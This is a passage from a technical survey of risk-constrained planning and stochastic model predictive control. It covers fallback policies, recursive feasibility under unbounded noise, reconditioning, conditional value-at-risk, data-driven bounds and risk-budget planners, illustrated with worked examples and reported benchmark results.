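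The planner could get an overestimate by calculating the risk of a specific policy, such as taking the steep route from firm ground and driving on in the sand. The total risk of this policy is 0.0634. Under a limit of 0.07, this certifies the first move, because the rover has a known way to finish within the limit. Under a limit of 0.05, the test fails, although the gentle route would have reduced the risk to 0.0478. Overestimates can therefore make the planner reject plans that it could have completed.

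The overestimate should be the risk of a policy the agent can carry out, not just any number above $U$. Otherwise the planner can approve a plan and then find nothing that passes its test at the next step, because the estimates further on are much higher. A real fallback policy prevents this because its risk now is exactly its immediate risk plus the average of its later risks, so its next action always passes.

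RAO\*, the search algorithm of Santana and colleagues, discards a branch only when even an underestimate of the remaining risk breaks the limit, so it never removes a feasible policy. It finds the best deterministic policy because it searches to the full horizon, where there is no remaining risk to estimate. Santana and colleagues demonstrated it on restoring a power supply and on planning for autonomous science agents. If the search stops early, the underestimates don't guarantee that the unfinished branches can stay within the limit.

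The speed of this search depends on how good the estimates are. An underestimate of zero is always valid but prunes very little. Ayton and Williams point out that good estimates are hard to develop when the environment is poorly known. In the worst case, RAO\* has to recompute the best policy each time it adds states to its search tree, and may go through every possible policy. The five-step problem with about 250,000 histories has about $7\times10^{72}$ policies.

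A planner could also keep both an underestimate and an overestimate of the risk for each state. It would discard a plan if the underestimate exceeds the limit, accept it if the overestimate stays within the limit, and search deeper only when the limit falls between the two.

### Estimates from learning and sampling

A learned predictor can estimate the missing number when calculating it exactly would take too long. Brázdil and colleagues trained one for their planner, RAlph. At each step, RAlph builds a search tree and uses the predictor to estimate the reward and risk beyond the tree's leaves. It then solves a linear program to find the randomised choice of actions that maximises expected reward while keeping the estimated risk within the limit. After the agent acts, RAlph updates the limit and searches again.

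The predictor in their experiments is a table that keeps, for each state, a running average of how often practice runs through that state later failed. This average therefore depends on the behaviour RAlph practised. It may be higher than $U$ if the agent practised carelessly, or lower if few of its practice runs happened to fail. So a planner can't rely on the predictor to discard or certify a plan.

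Brázdil and colleagues accept the loss of formal guarantees in exchange for speed. They compared RAlph with RAMCP, an earlier planner that searches without a learned predictor, on grid mazes with traps and gold ("Hallway") and on a random walk in which the agent must not lose all its wealth. The risks below are the shares of evaluation runs that failed:

| Task | Number of states | Limit | RAlph | RAMCP |
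|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway 1 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.094 | 0.082 |
| Hallway 2 | 44 | 0.10 | 0.075 | timed out |
| Hallway 3 | 1,136 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.649 |
| Hallway 4 | 6,553,600 | 0.10 | 0.062 | timed out |
| Random walk 1 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.234 |
| Random walk 2 | 200 | 0.05 | 0.007 | timed out |

RAlph stayed under the limit every time, which is good evidence that the method works on these tasks. Hallway 1 was close, with a measured risk of 0.094 over 1,000 evaluation runs, which is compatible with a true risk from about 0.076 to 0.112. When the linear program has no solution, RAlph raises the limit to the lowest risk it can find in its search tree. This is a sensible way to choose an action, but the original limit no longer applies.

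Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Conditioned Neural Motion Planning*, removed the search. They trained one neural network to choose actions and another, the *risk critic*, to predict execution risk using the same kind of recursion that defines it. Training penalises the action network by 10 times the amount by which the predicted risk exceeds the limit. Unlike the penalty $M$ in the example above, this penalty has no effect while the prediction is within the limit. Training can still favour a policy that breaks the limit if the gain in reward is large enough, and the predictions may be wrong.

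They tested the network in a small maze with one obstacle, where random disturbances made it impossible to avoid all risk. With the risk limit set to 0.2, the measured risk settled below it across five training runs. The agent needed as many steps to reach the goal as one trained without regard to risk, and its path was only slightly longer. They trained and tested the network in the same maze, so the result doesn't show whether the risk critic would be accurate elsewhere. Because the limit is an input to the network, a user can change it without retraining, and a planner could in principle enter a new promised limit at each step.

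Sampling raises a similar difficulty, as Jamgochian and colleagues found with a planner that simulates many possible futures. In one test, an agent on a line starts near position 2 without knowing exactly where it is. It can locate itself better near a light at around position 10, but it incurs a cost for every step it spends beyond a cliff at 12, and its expected cost must stay under 0.1. Moving 5 units towards the light is safe, since the agent can always turn back. The planner nevertheless estimated the cost of this move at 0.32, because it averaged over all the later actions it tried, including some that went over the cliff and that a sensible agent would never choose.

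When Jamgochian and colleagues passed back the cost of the cheapest later action instead of the average, the estimate fell to zero and the planner chose the move. This brings the estimate closer to $U$, which is also a minimum. But the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low, because it may come from an action whose samples happened to be low. They warn that their method is guaranteed to satisfy the constraint only as the amount of search goes to infinity, and that it can miss costly branches when there are infinitely many actions or observations. All three of their planners still kept the average cost below 0.1 over 100 simulated runs of this task.

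### The cost of computing the fallback

Dynamic programming for $U$ has to visit every state the agent might reach, once for each remaining step. That is manageable for a few million states, the size of the Mars landing problem that Ono and colleagues solved. The largest problem that Ayton and Williams report has about $3.5\times10^{13}$ states, and storing one four-byte number per state would take 140 terabytes. They object to receding-horizon methods with a fallback because guaranteeing feasibility takes additional planning, which may itself require searching a very large state space.

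The objection is strongest when risk depends on the whole route, as it does for the underwater vehicle. In other problems, much of the state affects only the reward, so the calculation of $U$ can leave it out. Hallway 4, a maze of 5 by 5 cells, has more than six million states because the model must record which pieces of gold the robot has collected, and each piece doubles the number of states. The gold has no effect on the traps, so $U$ depends only on the robot's cell and the direction it faces, and there are at most 100 combinations of these. The robot can avoid all further traps by turning on the spot until the run ends. A planner with that fallback and promised limits could have guaranteed the risk limit in this maze without a learned predictor.

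A planner can also save work by using the risk of one convenient fallback policy, such as stopping or returning to base, instead of computing the minimum risk. It then needs to consider only the states that this policy can reach, and it can estimate the risk by simulation. If 3,000 simulated runs of the fallback end without a failure, its risk is below 0.001 with 95% confidence. This confidence applies to each state separately. If a search checks 1,000 leaves this way, up to 50 of the bounds may be too low on average, and a planner that selects for low risk will tend to favour those leaves.

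Recent theoretical work studies how quickly the constrained problem itself can be solved. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses several open questions about its complexity, including whether polynomial-time algorithms exist when the states are continuous. An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states would still be slow on a problem like Hallway 4 with many more pieces of gold, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of pieces.

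All of these methods also assume a fixed risk limit. If the limit rises with expected reward, $U$ is not enough to decide whether a plan is acceptable, because the least risky continuation may earn too little to justify the risk the agent takes before it.

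## Keeping feasibility when disturbances are unbounded or known only from data

The rover and the drone could each reach only a few states, so a planner could compute the minimum future risk of each state in advance. A temperature or a position can take any value, and a random disturbance can push it to any other, so control engineers prove recursive feasibility for a whole region of states at once. Their standard proof fails unless the disturbances have a known maximum size, and the available fixes give different guarantees.

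### The standard proof

Imagine a chemical reactor that must stay within 10 degrees of its target temperature. Left alone, its deviation $x_k$ doubles every minute. The controller can add or remove up to 6 degrees per minute, and a disturbance $w_k$ adds or removes up to 1:

$$x_{k+1}=2x_k+u_k+w_k,\qquad |x_k|\le10,\quad |u_k|\le6,\quad |w_k|\le1 .$$

A planner that looks one minute ahead and enforces only the 10-degree limit may let the deviation grow to 9 degrees. From there, even full cooling leads to a deviation of about $2\times9-6=12$ degrees, so no available action keeps it within the limit.

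To prevent this, the planner computes temperatures $z_i$ as if there were no disturbances and keeps some cooling power in reserve. One minute after each disturbance $w$, the controller will cancel its effect with a correction of $-2w$. This takes up to 2 of the 6 degrees available, so planned actions after the first may use only 4. Planned temperatures after the first must stay within 9 degrees to leave room for one disturbance. The plan must also end in a terminal set, here $|z_N|\le4$, where the action $-z_N$ holds the planned temperature steady and needs at most 4 degrees.

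Suppose the planner has such a plan, with actions $v_0,\dots,v_{N-1}$. It carries out $v_0$ and then measures the temperature $z_1+w_k$. A valid new plan follows from the old one:

1. Drop $v_0$, which the controller has already carried out.
2. Shift the rest forward by one step and change its first action to $v_1-2w_k$. This returns the temperature to the old plan, because $2(z_1+w_k)+v_1-2w_k=z_2$, and it needs at most $4+2=6$ degrees.
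3. Keep the other actions, which still satisfy their limits.
4. Append the action $-z_N$, so that the new plan also ends in the terminal set.

The new plan may be poor, but it shows that the planning problem has a solution, and the same argument applies at every later step. *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* also uses this "shifted-sequence argument". For the reactor, a plan exists whenever the deviation is at most 5 degrees. Every plan keeps the predicted next deviation to at most 4 degrees, and the disturbance adds at most 1, so the actual next deviation is at most 5 and a plan exists again.

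### Where Gaussian noise breaks it

If the disturbances instead follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 0.4 degrees, about 1.2% of them exceed 1 degree in magnitude. Suppose the plan aims for a deviation of 4 degrees and a disturbance of 1.3 degrees raises it to 5.3. Step 2 or step 4 may then need an input of $-4-2.6=-6.6$ degrees, which is more cooling than the controller can supply. Full cooling reduces the deviation only to 4.6 degrees, from which no planned action can reach the terminal set.

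The reactor would probably recover anyway, since without further disturbances full cooling reduces the deviation from 5.3 degrees to 4.6 and then 3.2. But above 6 degrees, the doubling adds more than full cooling removes, so a deviation of 6.5 grows to 7, 8, 10 and 14.

A Gaussian disturbance can be of any size, so it can throw the system out of any bounded region, and Fiacchini and colleagues note that over unlimited time this almost surely happens. A different terminal set or a longer window does not prevent it, and no controller can keep the reactor, with its limited cooling, safe forever. Bartos, Didier and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic MPC with Online-optimized Policies and Closed-loop Guarantees*, describe the inability to handle hard limits on the control input as a general limitation when disturbances are unbounded. Many methods therefore allow the planned input to exceed its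 limit with a small probability, which makes sense only if the equipment can deliver the extra input.

### Protecting the next step

For bounded disturbances, Lorenzen and colleagues combine tightened limits with a constraint on the first step. Every possible first disturbance must lead to a state from which the planner can find another plan. For the reactor, this means $|2x_k+u_k|\le4$. Later steps need to satisfy the safety limit only with the required probability, because the planner will revise them. The planning problem then always has a solution, and the original chance constraint holds.

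The hard part is finding the states from which another plan exists. Chen and Doerschel (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic MPC under Disturbance-Affine Feedback Policies*, explain why looking one step further is not enough. Suppose the planner also requires the rest of its plan to satisfy the chance constraints after any first disturbance. At the next step, the old plan still meets the ordinary constraints, but it may not meet the added requirement, which the planner will impose again. Guaranteeing that it meets both would take a condition on the first two disturbances, then on the first three, and so on. Chen and Doerschel end this regress by requiring the plan to finish in a terminal set that is safe against every possible disturbance, so the conditions only need to cover disturbances within the planning window. These conditions still add many constraints and variables to the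 problem.

### Accepting or discounting a loss of feasibility

Ono (2012) allowed unbounded noise by weakening the guarantee. Under *probabilistic resolvability*, the next planning problem has a solution with at least a stated probability instead of with certainty. If the reactor's planner always aims for 4 degrees, any disturbance above 1 degree makes its next problem unsolvable, which happens with probability 0.0062 at each step. The chance that the problem stays solvable for 100 steps is then $0.9938^{100}\approx0.54$. If the planner aims for the target temperature instead, only a disturbance of more than 5 degrees, or 12.5 standard deviations, can make the problem unsolvable.

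A guarantee of this kind leaves open what the agent does once it has no plan. To get a bound on the total risk, one can count every loss of feasibility as a failure:

$$\Pr(\text{failure})\le\Pr(\text{feasibility lost})+\Pr(\text{failure while a plan exists}).$$

This is often pessimistic, since a reactor at 5.3 degrees would probably recover.

Yan, Goulart and Cannon changed the limit itself. They cap a discounted sum of violation probabilities over an infinite run,

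$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\Pr(\text{violation at step }k)\le e ,$$

where $\gamma<1$. Discounting again makes late failures count for almost nothing. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $e=0.5$, the limit allows a 5% chance of violation at every step. But it also allows a policy that is perfectly safe for steps 0 to 28 and violates the constraint at every step after that, because $0.9^{29}/0.1\approx0.47$.

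### Planning from the predicted state

The shifted plan fails under Gaussian noise because it has to start from the measured state, which may be far from the predicted one. It would still work if the new plan started from the predicted state. For example, if the old plan predicted 4 degrees and the reactor is at 5.3, the planner plans from 4, and a separate correction handles the remaining 1.3 degrees.

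The actual state is $x_k=z_k+e_k$, where $z_k$ is the planned state and $e_k$ is the error. If the correction rule is fixed in advance, the error depends only on the noise, so an engineer can calculate beforehand a region that contains the error with the required probability. The engineer then keeps $z_k$ far enough inside the safety limit that $z_k+e_k$ is safe for every error in the region. The probability that $x_k$ is safe is therefore at least the probability that the error stays in its region. For the reactor, the error is the last disturbance, which is smaller than 0.78 degrees with 95% probability. Planned deviations of up to 9.22 degrees therefore meet a 5% limit on violations at each step.

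Engineers call this *indirect feedback* because the measured state affects the planner's objective but not its constraints. It preserves the original chance constraint if the first problem has a solution and the controller can always make the correction. At 5.3 degrees, the reactor may need a total action of $-6.6$, which breaks its input limit.

Fiacchini and colleagues object that these methods cannot be started from a state where the problem has no solution, yet allow the same state later in a run by planning from a fictitious one. The objection is right if the risk limit must hold given the present state, but the methods are consistent if the limit applies only to the probability at the start.

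### Relaxing the limit after a bad disturbance

Fiacchini and colleagues plan from the measured state. If no plan satisfies the constraints, the planner enlarges the permitted region until the problem is solvable, and a heavy penalty keeps the enlargement factor as close to 1 as possible. For a reactor at 5.3 degrees with a one-step window, a factor of 1.15 is enough because it extends the terminal set from 4 to 4.6 degrees.

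The problem then always has a solution, and at each future step the state stays in the enlarged region with the required probability. This guarantee matches the original chance constraint only when the factor is 1. Fiacchini and colleagues prove that, under conditions on the system and the noise, the factor tends to 1 on average.

They simulated a simple system with a position and a velocity, and compared their relaxation method with the standard method, which switches to the predicted state whenever the measured state has no solution. When the system started well inside the feasible region, the average costs were nearly equal, at 2,951 and 2,956. Near the edge of the region, the average cost was 8,584 with relaxation and 11,085 with the standard method. From slightly further out, the standard method had no solution.

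The relaxed planner put no limit on its first input in these comparisons. For the start outside the feasible region, Fiacchini and colleagues also tried a hard limit on that input, which raised the average cost from 9,999 to 15,460. With the hard limit, the state was still outside the planner's safe region after four steps in every run, whereas without it the state had returned after one step in every run. A hard limit also invalidates their proof of recursive feasibility, because the old plan may contain an input that is not allowed in the new problem.

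### Updating the required probability

Bartos and colleagues also plan from the measured state, but they keep the original limit. After each disturbance, their method, which they call *reconditioning*, computes how likely the old plan now is to satisfy the constraint at each future step. The new plan must be at least as likely to satisfy it at each of those steps.

Suppose a quantity at step 2 is the sum of two Gaussian disturbances, each with standard deviation 1, and must stay below 1.81 with probability 0.90. If the first disturbance is $+1$, the second must be below 0.81, which has probability 0.79, so the new plan has to achieve only 0.79. If the first disturbance is $-1$, the requirement rises to 0.998. The required probability averages exactly 0.90 over all possible first disturbances.

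The old plan always meets the updated requirement, so the problem remains feasible. Each new plan is at least as likely to satisfy the constraint as the one before it, so the overall probability never falls below the original requirement. The promised limits for the drone worked the same way. Bartos and colleagues extend the idea to continuous states, using the fact that all the relevant distributions are Gaussian for a linear system with Gaussian noise.

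Reconditioning can also remove a requirement entirely. If a disturbance makes it certain that the old plan will violate a constraint at some step, the required probability of satisfying the constraint at that step falls to zero. The new plan may then violate it by any amount, and only the objective discourages a large violation.

Bartos and colleagues tested the method on a simulated building. The controller planned 6 steps ahead and had to keep a room above 21°C with 70% probability at each step while saving on heating. The table gives the results of 5,000 runs of 10 steps each, and the satisfaction rate is for the worst step.

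| Planner | Constraint satisfied | Average cost | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconditioning | 69.4% | −18.86 | 12.9 ms |
| Reconditioning with a looser terminal condition | 69.7% | −19.65 | 21.7 ms |
| Worst-case margins, constraints softened if necessary | 91.2% | −18.72 | 2.0 ms |
| Indirect feedback with a re-optimized correction rule | 0.0% | −115.67 | 28.0 ms |
| First policy, never replanned | 69.6% | −18.85 | – |

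The results just below 70% are consistent with the guarantee, since the sampling error is about 0.65 percentage points. Replanning barely helped in the fully proven version, because each new plan had to end exactly where the old one did. The looser terminal condition improved the objective value by 4%, but it is checked for only a finite number of later steps, which Bartos and colleagues treat as an approximation.

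The planner with indirect feedback failed because it re-optimized its correction rule at each step. This made the error depend on the plans, which violates an assumption of the proof for indirect feedback. A fixed correction rule would have avoided this.

### Limiting how bad the worst outcomes are

A chance constraint limits how often violations happen but not how severe they are. Suppose two plans each stop 1 cm short of a barrier in 96% of runs and overshoot it in the other 4%, one by 1 cm and the other by 100 cm. Both meet a 5% limit on the probability of overshooting. Both also have a *value-at-risk* of $-1$ cm at the 95% level, which is the lowest value that the overshoot stays at or below with probability at least 95%.

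*Conditional value-at-risk* is the average of the worst outcomes, here the worst 5%. For the first plan it is $(4\times1-1\times1)/5=0.6$ cm, and for the second it is $(4\times100-1\times1)/5=79.8$ cm. For an outcome $Y$ and a worst fraction $\alpha$, the general definition is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\alpha}(Y)=\frac1\alpha\int_0^{\alpha}\mathrm{VaR}_{1-\beta}(Y)\,d\beta .$$

For a Gaussian outcome with $\alpha=0.05$, value-at-risk lies 1.64 standard deviations above the mean and conditional value-at-risk 2.06. A limit on value-at-risk is the same as a chance constraint. The same limit on conditional value-at-risk is stricter, so any plan that meets it also meets the chance constraint.

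The stricter measure, conditional value-at-risk, is useful when violations differ in severity. If the only outcomes are failure, with a loss of 1, and no failure, with a loss of 0, then a failure probability $p\le\alpha$ gives a conditional value-at-risk of $p/\alpha$. Capping this at 0.4 with $\alpha=0.05$ is equivalent to a chance constraint that limits the failure probability to 0.02.

Dixit, Ahmadi and Burdick proposed constraints of this kind for motion planning, using *entropic value-at-risk*, which is at least as strict as conditional value-at-risk. *Closed-loop analysis of linear stochastic MPC with risk-averse constraints* proves that such limits can survive replanning. It uses indirect feedback and two properties of risk measures. Adding a known amount to every outcome raises the measured risk $\rho$ by the same amount, so

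$$\rho(z_k+e_k)=z_k+\rho(e_k)$$

for a known planned state $z_k$. To keep the risk below a limit $c$, the planner therefore makes sure that $z_k\le c-\rho(e_k)$.

After replanning, $z_k$ is random because the plans depend on measurements. But every plan satisfies the same inequality, so $x_k$ is at most $c-\rho(e_k)+e_k$ in every run. By the second property, an outcome that is never larger than another cannot have a higher risk, so $\rho(x_k)\le c$.

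The proof allows non-Gaussian noise, but the practical version of the algorithm assumes Gaussian noise. In 15,000 simulated runs of a voltage converter, the constraint held for all four measures tested, including expected value.

### Noise known only from data

The methods so far require the engineer to know either the noise distribution or a bound on the noise. Recorded data can replace some of this knowledge, but each data-based method needs other assumptions to turn the data into a guarantee.

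*Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* assumes access to recordings of whole disturbance sequences, drawn independently from the same source as the next run. Disturbances within a sequence may depend on each other. The method scores each recording by its largest error at any step relative to the typical spread at that step. With 500 scores and a target of 90%, the planner uses the 451st smallest score as its bound. The next run's score is equally likely to take any of the 501 possible ranks, so the probability that it stays within the bound is at least 451/501, or 90.02%. Indirect feedback then extends this bound to the replanned system.

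The guarantee covers the whole run at once and does not depend on the shape of the distribution. The usual alternative combines Chebyshev's worst-case inequality with Boole's inequality. For the paper's simulated pendulum, which has two state variables and needs bounds for 120 steps, this alternative requires a margin of $\sqrt{2\times120/0.1}\approx49$ standard deviations.

In a version where the controller saw only noisy measurements, 92.3% of new error sequences stayed within the conformal bound and 99% of 1,000 runs satisfied the constraints, against a target of 90% over 100 steps. The 99% figure was higher because the task kept the pendulum away from its limits. This version requires recordings of the disturbances and measurement noise, which an engineer would normally have to estimate.

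The 90% is also an average over possible sets of recordings. An unlucky set can give a bound that is too small, and the engineer cannot tell when this has happened. Adjusting the method can limit the probability of this, but it requires a larger margin.

Chen and Doerschel protect against a noise distribution that differs somewhat from the recorded one. Their planner limits the conditional value-at-risk under the worst distribution within a chosen *Wasserstein distance* of the data. This distance measures how much probability one must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Unlike the original chance constraint, the limit reduces to linear inequalities that a standard solver can handle.

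Their proof of recursive feasibility relies on a known bound on the disturbances, not on the recordings. The chance constraint is less certain, since it holds only if the true distribution lies within the chosen distance. A larger distance makes that more likely but also makes the planner more cautious. In simulations, their planner could start from more states than planners with a fixed correction rule and performed better on average.

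Teutsch and Leibold (2026), in *Stochastic Data-driven Predictive Control of Linear Systems with Sub-Gaussian Disturbances*, also do without an exact model of the system. They predict its behaviour from recorded inputs and outputs, and assume that the noise is *sub-Gaussian*, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with a known spread. All bounded noise is sub-Gaussian.

The planner splits the allowed violation probability equally between errors in the learned predictions and future disturbances. For a 5% limit, the disturbances alone require a margin of $\sqrt{2\ln 40}\approx2.7$ times the spread, compared with 1.64 for Gaussian noise and a known model. Prediction errors require a further margin.

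The engineer must also know bounds on the system's unknown parameters and a correction rule that stabilizes every system within those bounds. If the noise is unbounded, the data may not provide firm bounds, so Teutsch and Leibold suggest using a confidence set instead. The true system may lie outside this set, which adds another chance of error. Their guarantee applies from the last measured state at which the problem had a solution, so the starting point for measuring risk can change during the run.

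### Which repairs keep the original limit

| Repair | Main condition | Is the original limit guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint on the first step | bounded disturbances | yes |
| Feasibility with a stated probability | known noise distribution | only if losing feasibility counts as failure |
| Discounted violations | the limit may ignore the distant future | no |
| Planning from the predicted state | correction rule fixed in advance | yes, as judged at the start |
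| Relaxing the limit | the permitted region may grow | only while the factor is 1 |
| Reconditioning | Gaussian noise and a linear system | yes, as judged at the start |

Replacing the chance constraint with a limit on conditional value-at-risk is stricter, so a plan that satisfies the new limit also satisfies the chance constraint. Using data leaves the limit unchanged, but the guarantee then depends on whether the recorded data represent the next run.

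If the noise is Gaussian and the linear model is good, reconditioning looks like the best choice in principle, because it uses the measured state and keeps the original limit. In the building test, though, the fully proved version was hardly better than never replanning. Indirect feedback with a fixed correction rule is simpler and works with more kinds of noise. Relaxation suits cases where the system may start in or reach a state from which no plan can meet the original limit.

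Most of these guarantees apply to each step separately, so protecting a whole mission would again require very strict limits per step. The conformal method avoids this by bounding the error over the whole run. Fiacchini and colleagues leave limits on whole missions to future work. Bartos and colleagues adapted reconditioning from an earlier method designed for such limits.

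## Charging every step to one risk budget

The third answer treats the limit as a single budget for the whole run. The planner subtracts each action's risk from the budget, and the next window may use only what remains. Under this rule, the car on the racetrack could not have used the same allowance twice.

### Two ways to keep the account

Suppose the limit for the run is 0.10 and the first action has a risk of 0.04. Subtraction leaves a budget of 0.06. But the rest of the run takes place only if the agent survives the first action, which has probability 0.96. Conditioning on survival therefore leaves $0.06/0.96=0.0625$. For a budget $\rho$ and an action with risk $r$, the two rules are

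$$\rho-r\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\rho-r}{1-r}.$$

Conditioning on survival is exact. If the agent then uses the full 0.0625, its total risk is $0.04+0.96\times0.0625=0.10$. Subtraction leaves only 0.06, so the total is at most $0.04+0.96\times0.06=0.0976$ and at least 0.0024 of the allowance goes unused.

Subtraction relies on Boole's inequality (the *union bound*) and adds up the risks of the separate steps. The sum may be too high but never too low. In the example, the planner counts the full 0.06 risk of the later actions, although 4% of runs never reach them.

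This waste is tiny when the limit is strict. A hundred actions that each carry a risk of 0.001 use up a budget of 0.10, though their true total risk is 0.095. With a limit of one in a million, the waste is less than a millionth of the limit. It is large only when the limit is loose. In Brázdil and colleagues' example with a limit of 0.6, subtraction would leave the surviving agent a budget of 0.1 instead of 0.2.

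The conditional rule follows from the recursion for execution risk. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) uses it, as Santana and colleagues did, to discard actions that are certain to break the limit, and extends the method to continuous states and observations. After the action with a risk of 0.04, the execution risk must average at most 0.0625 over everything the agent might observe next. Suppose there are two equally likely observations, and the risk after one of them is at least 0.02. The risk after the other can then be at most

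$$\frac{0.0625-0.5\times0.02}{0.5}=0.105 .$$

If the immediate risk there is already higher than 0.105, the planner can discard the action without searching further.

Because 0.0625 is an average, a planner can allot more risk to one successor and less to another, as the drone in strong wind required. A planner that simply subtracts leaves 0.06 after every outcome. After an unlucky outcome, the agent may then have no plan that fits the budget and need some other way to stay safe.

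The union bound can waste more of the risk budget when the planner adds up collision probabilities predicted in advance, because one encounter may put the vehicle in collision at several steps in a row and be counted at each of them. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) measures the effect on a simulated steerable vehicle. Planning with the union bound produced a worse trade-off between cost and safety than planning with the exact probability. The bound also made the resulting policy look less safe than it was.

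The planner must also decide how to allocate the risk budget. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) treats risk as a limited resource and divides it among the constraints to minimize cost. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) calls this division the main challenge of the approach. Giving every step an equal share is simple, but it allows a truck as much risk on an empty road as at a junction, where accepting more risk could spare it a long wait.

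### The risk-budget algorithm

Huang and colleagues built a receding-horizon planner that subtracts risk from a budget and keeps an emergency stop in reserve. Their limit, an *interval risk bound*, can grow with time:

$$\Pr(\text{collision at some step from }0\text{ to }T)\le\rho_0+\delta T .$$

In this formula $\delta$ is the extra risk allowed for each step, whereas in earlier sections it was the limit for the whole run. Setting $\delta=0$ gives a fixed limit of $\rho_0$ for a task. Setting $\rho_0=0$ and $\delta=p/10^6$ allows a collision probability of $p$ per million steps, which suits a vehicle whose task has no natural end point.

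The vehicle plans from a belief $b$. Let $g(b)$ be the probability that it is in collision under that belief. An emergency stop means braking as hard as possible for at most $t_{\text{stop}}$ steps, and the risk of one that starts from $b$ is at most

$$g^{\text{stop}}(b)=\sum_{\tau=1}^{t_{\text{stop}}}g\big(b^{(\tau)}\big),$$

where $b^{(\tau)}$ is the belief after $\tau$ steps of braking without any new observations.

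At step $k$, with a budget of $\rho_k$, the planner looks for the $N$ actions that minimise

$$\sum_{i=k}^{k+N-1}c(b_i,u_i)+c_f(b_{k+N})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i=k+1}^{k+N}\big[g(b_i)+g^{\text{stop}}(b_i)\big]\le\rho_k .$$

Here $c$ is the expected cost of taking action $u_i$ from belief $b_i$, and $c_f$ is a cost for where the plan ends. The whole algorithm is then:

1. Start with a budget of $\rho_0$.
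2. Try to solve the planning problem with the current budget.
3. If it has a solution, subtract $g(b_{k+1})+g^{\text{stop}}(b_{k+1})$ from the budget and carry out the first action.
4. If it has no solution, brake, or stay put if the vehicle is already stationary. Subtract nothing.
5. Add $\delta$ to the budget, take a new observation and return to step 2.

Each step's charge includes the risk of an emergency stop because the vehicle will have to brake if the next planning problem has no solution.

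Suppose the risk budget is 0.010. The next action carries a 0.001 risk of collision, and a stop straight afterwards would add 0.002, so the planner subtracts 0.003 from the budget. If the next planning problem has a solution, the vehicle doesn't need to stop, but the planner does not add the 0.002 back. Three such actions use 0.009 of the budget, though only 0.003 of that is the risk of the actions themselves.

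The planner must predict the first step without assuming any future observation, because the charge depends on that prediction. It may use a rougher method for later steps. Huang and colleagues optimistically assume that the most likely observations will arrive. The risk limit still holds because the planner recalculates the risk of each later action before carrying it out. If the forecast was too optimistic, the vehicle may have to brake or take a slower route.

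### Why the total stays within the bound

The proof shows that if the planning problem has a solution at step $k$, the probability of a collision from then until $T$ is at most $\rho_k+\delta(T-k)$. It works backwards from the end of the run, assuming that the claim holds at the next step where the problem has a solution, whichever step that is.

Let $\rho'$ be the budget just after the planner has paid for the first action, so

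$$\rho'=\rho_k-g(b_{k+1})-g^{\text{stop}}(b_{k+1}).$$

Until the problem next has a solution, at step $l$, the planner subtracts nothing more and adds $\delta$ at every step. The budget is then $\rho_l=\rho'+\delta(l-k)$. By assumption, the risk from step $l$ onwards is at most

$$\rho_l+\delta(T-l)=\rho'+\delta(T-k).$$

The right-hand side does not contain $l$, so the bound is the same however long the vehicle has to brake or wait. Call it $R$, and let $q$ be the probability that the problem has a solution at the very next step. A collision can now happen in three ways:

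- The first action leads straight to one, with probability $g(b_{k+1})$.
- The next problem has a solution and the vehicle collides later, with probability at most $qR$.
- The next problem has no solution. The vehicle may collide while braking, with probability at most $g^{\text{stop}}(b_{k+1})$, or after it sets off again, with probability at most $(1-q)R$.

These add up to

$$g(b_{k+1})+g^{\text{stop}}(b_{k+1})+R=\rho_k+\delta(T-k),$$

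which is the claim for step $k$. At step 0, the bound is $\rho_0+\delta T$. The length of the window does not appear anywhere in the argument, so the guarantee holds even for a planner that looks one step ahead.

Huang and colleagues describe their planner as recursively feasible, but its planning problem can become infeasible in the middle of a run. They guarantee that the vehicle can then stop at a risk the planner has already charged to the budget. The vehicle may also get stuck. If $\delta=0$ and it has used up its budget, it can move only when moving adds no risk, so it may wait until the end of the run. A positive $\delta$ refills the budget while it waits.

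### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the first planning problem has a solution, so it does not apply if the vehicle starts in a situation where even braking is too dangerous.

The emergency stop must always work, so Huang and colleagues assume that full braking stops the vehicle within $t_{\text{stop}}$ steps from any starting point. This is reasonable for a truck on a dry yard, but an aeroplane in flight can't brake to a stop, and ice could make a truck take much longer to stop than planned.

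The predictions must also be correct. The planner subtracts the risk its model predicts from the budget, so if the model predicts half the true risk, the true total can reach twice the budget. Huang and colleagues assume the models have been trained and validated separately.

The fourth assumption, *passive safety*, is part of the definition of a collision. It counts a stationary vehicle as safe even if another vehicle hits it. A truck that brakes in the middle of a junction and stays there therefore adds nothing to the measured risk once it stops. Without this assumption, a stationary vehicle could keep accumulating risk, and the proof would need a bound on the danger of waiting.

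Newer systems differ in how they treat a stationary robot. In *Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning* (2026), a robot follows its current plan through a building while a language model interprets a sign or a delivery request. If the model takes too long, a braking controller stops the robot. A close call is either contact with a pedestrian while the robot is moving or a separation of less than 10 cm. *SANDO* (2026), which plans flights among moving obstacles, ends each plan with a stop that is collision-free only until the planning window ends. An obstacle may enter that position afterwards, so the method does not guarantee safety if the aircraft finds no new plan and hovers there.

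### Tests in a trailer yard

Huang and colleagues first tested their planner on a simulated T-junction in a yard for lorry trailers, where another vehicle was turning left across its path. The planner chose only the speed, along a fixed route. The limit was 0.01 for the whole task, with $\delta=0$, which they made high so that they could measure collisions in a reasonable number of trials. They ran 1,000 trials with each of four planners:

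| Planner | Collision rate | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| One plan for the whole run, never revised | 0.007 ± 0.003 | 24.68 |
| Replanning under a fixed limit | 0.001 ± 0.001 | 24.18 |
| Replanning with optimistic predictions | 0.015 ± 0.004 | 23.87 |
| Risk budget | 0.010 ± 0.003 | 24.02 |

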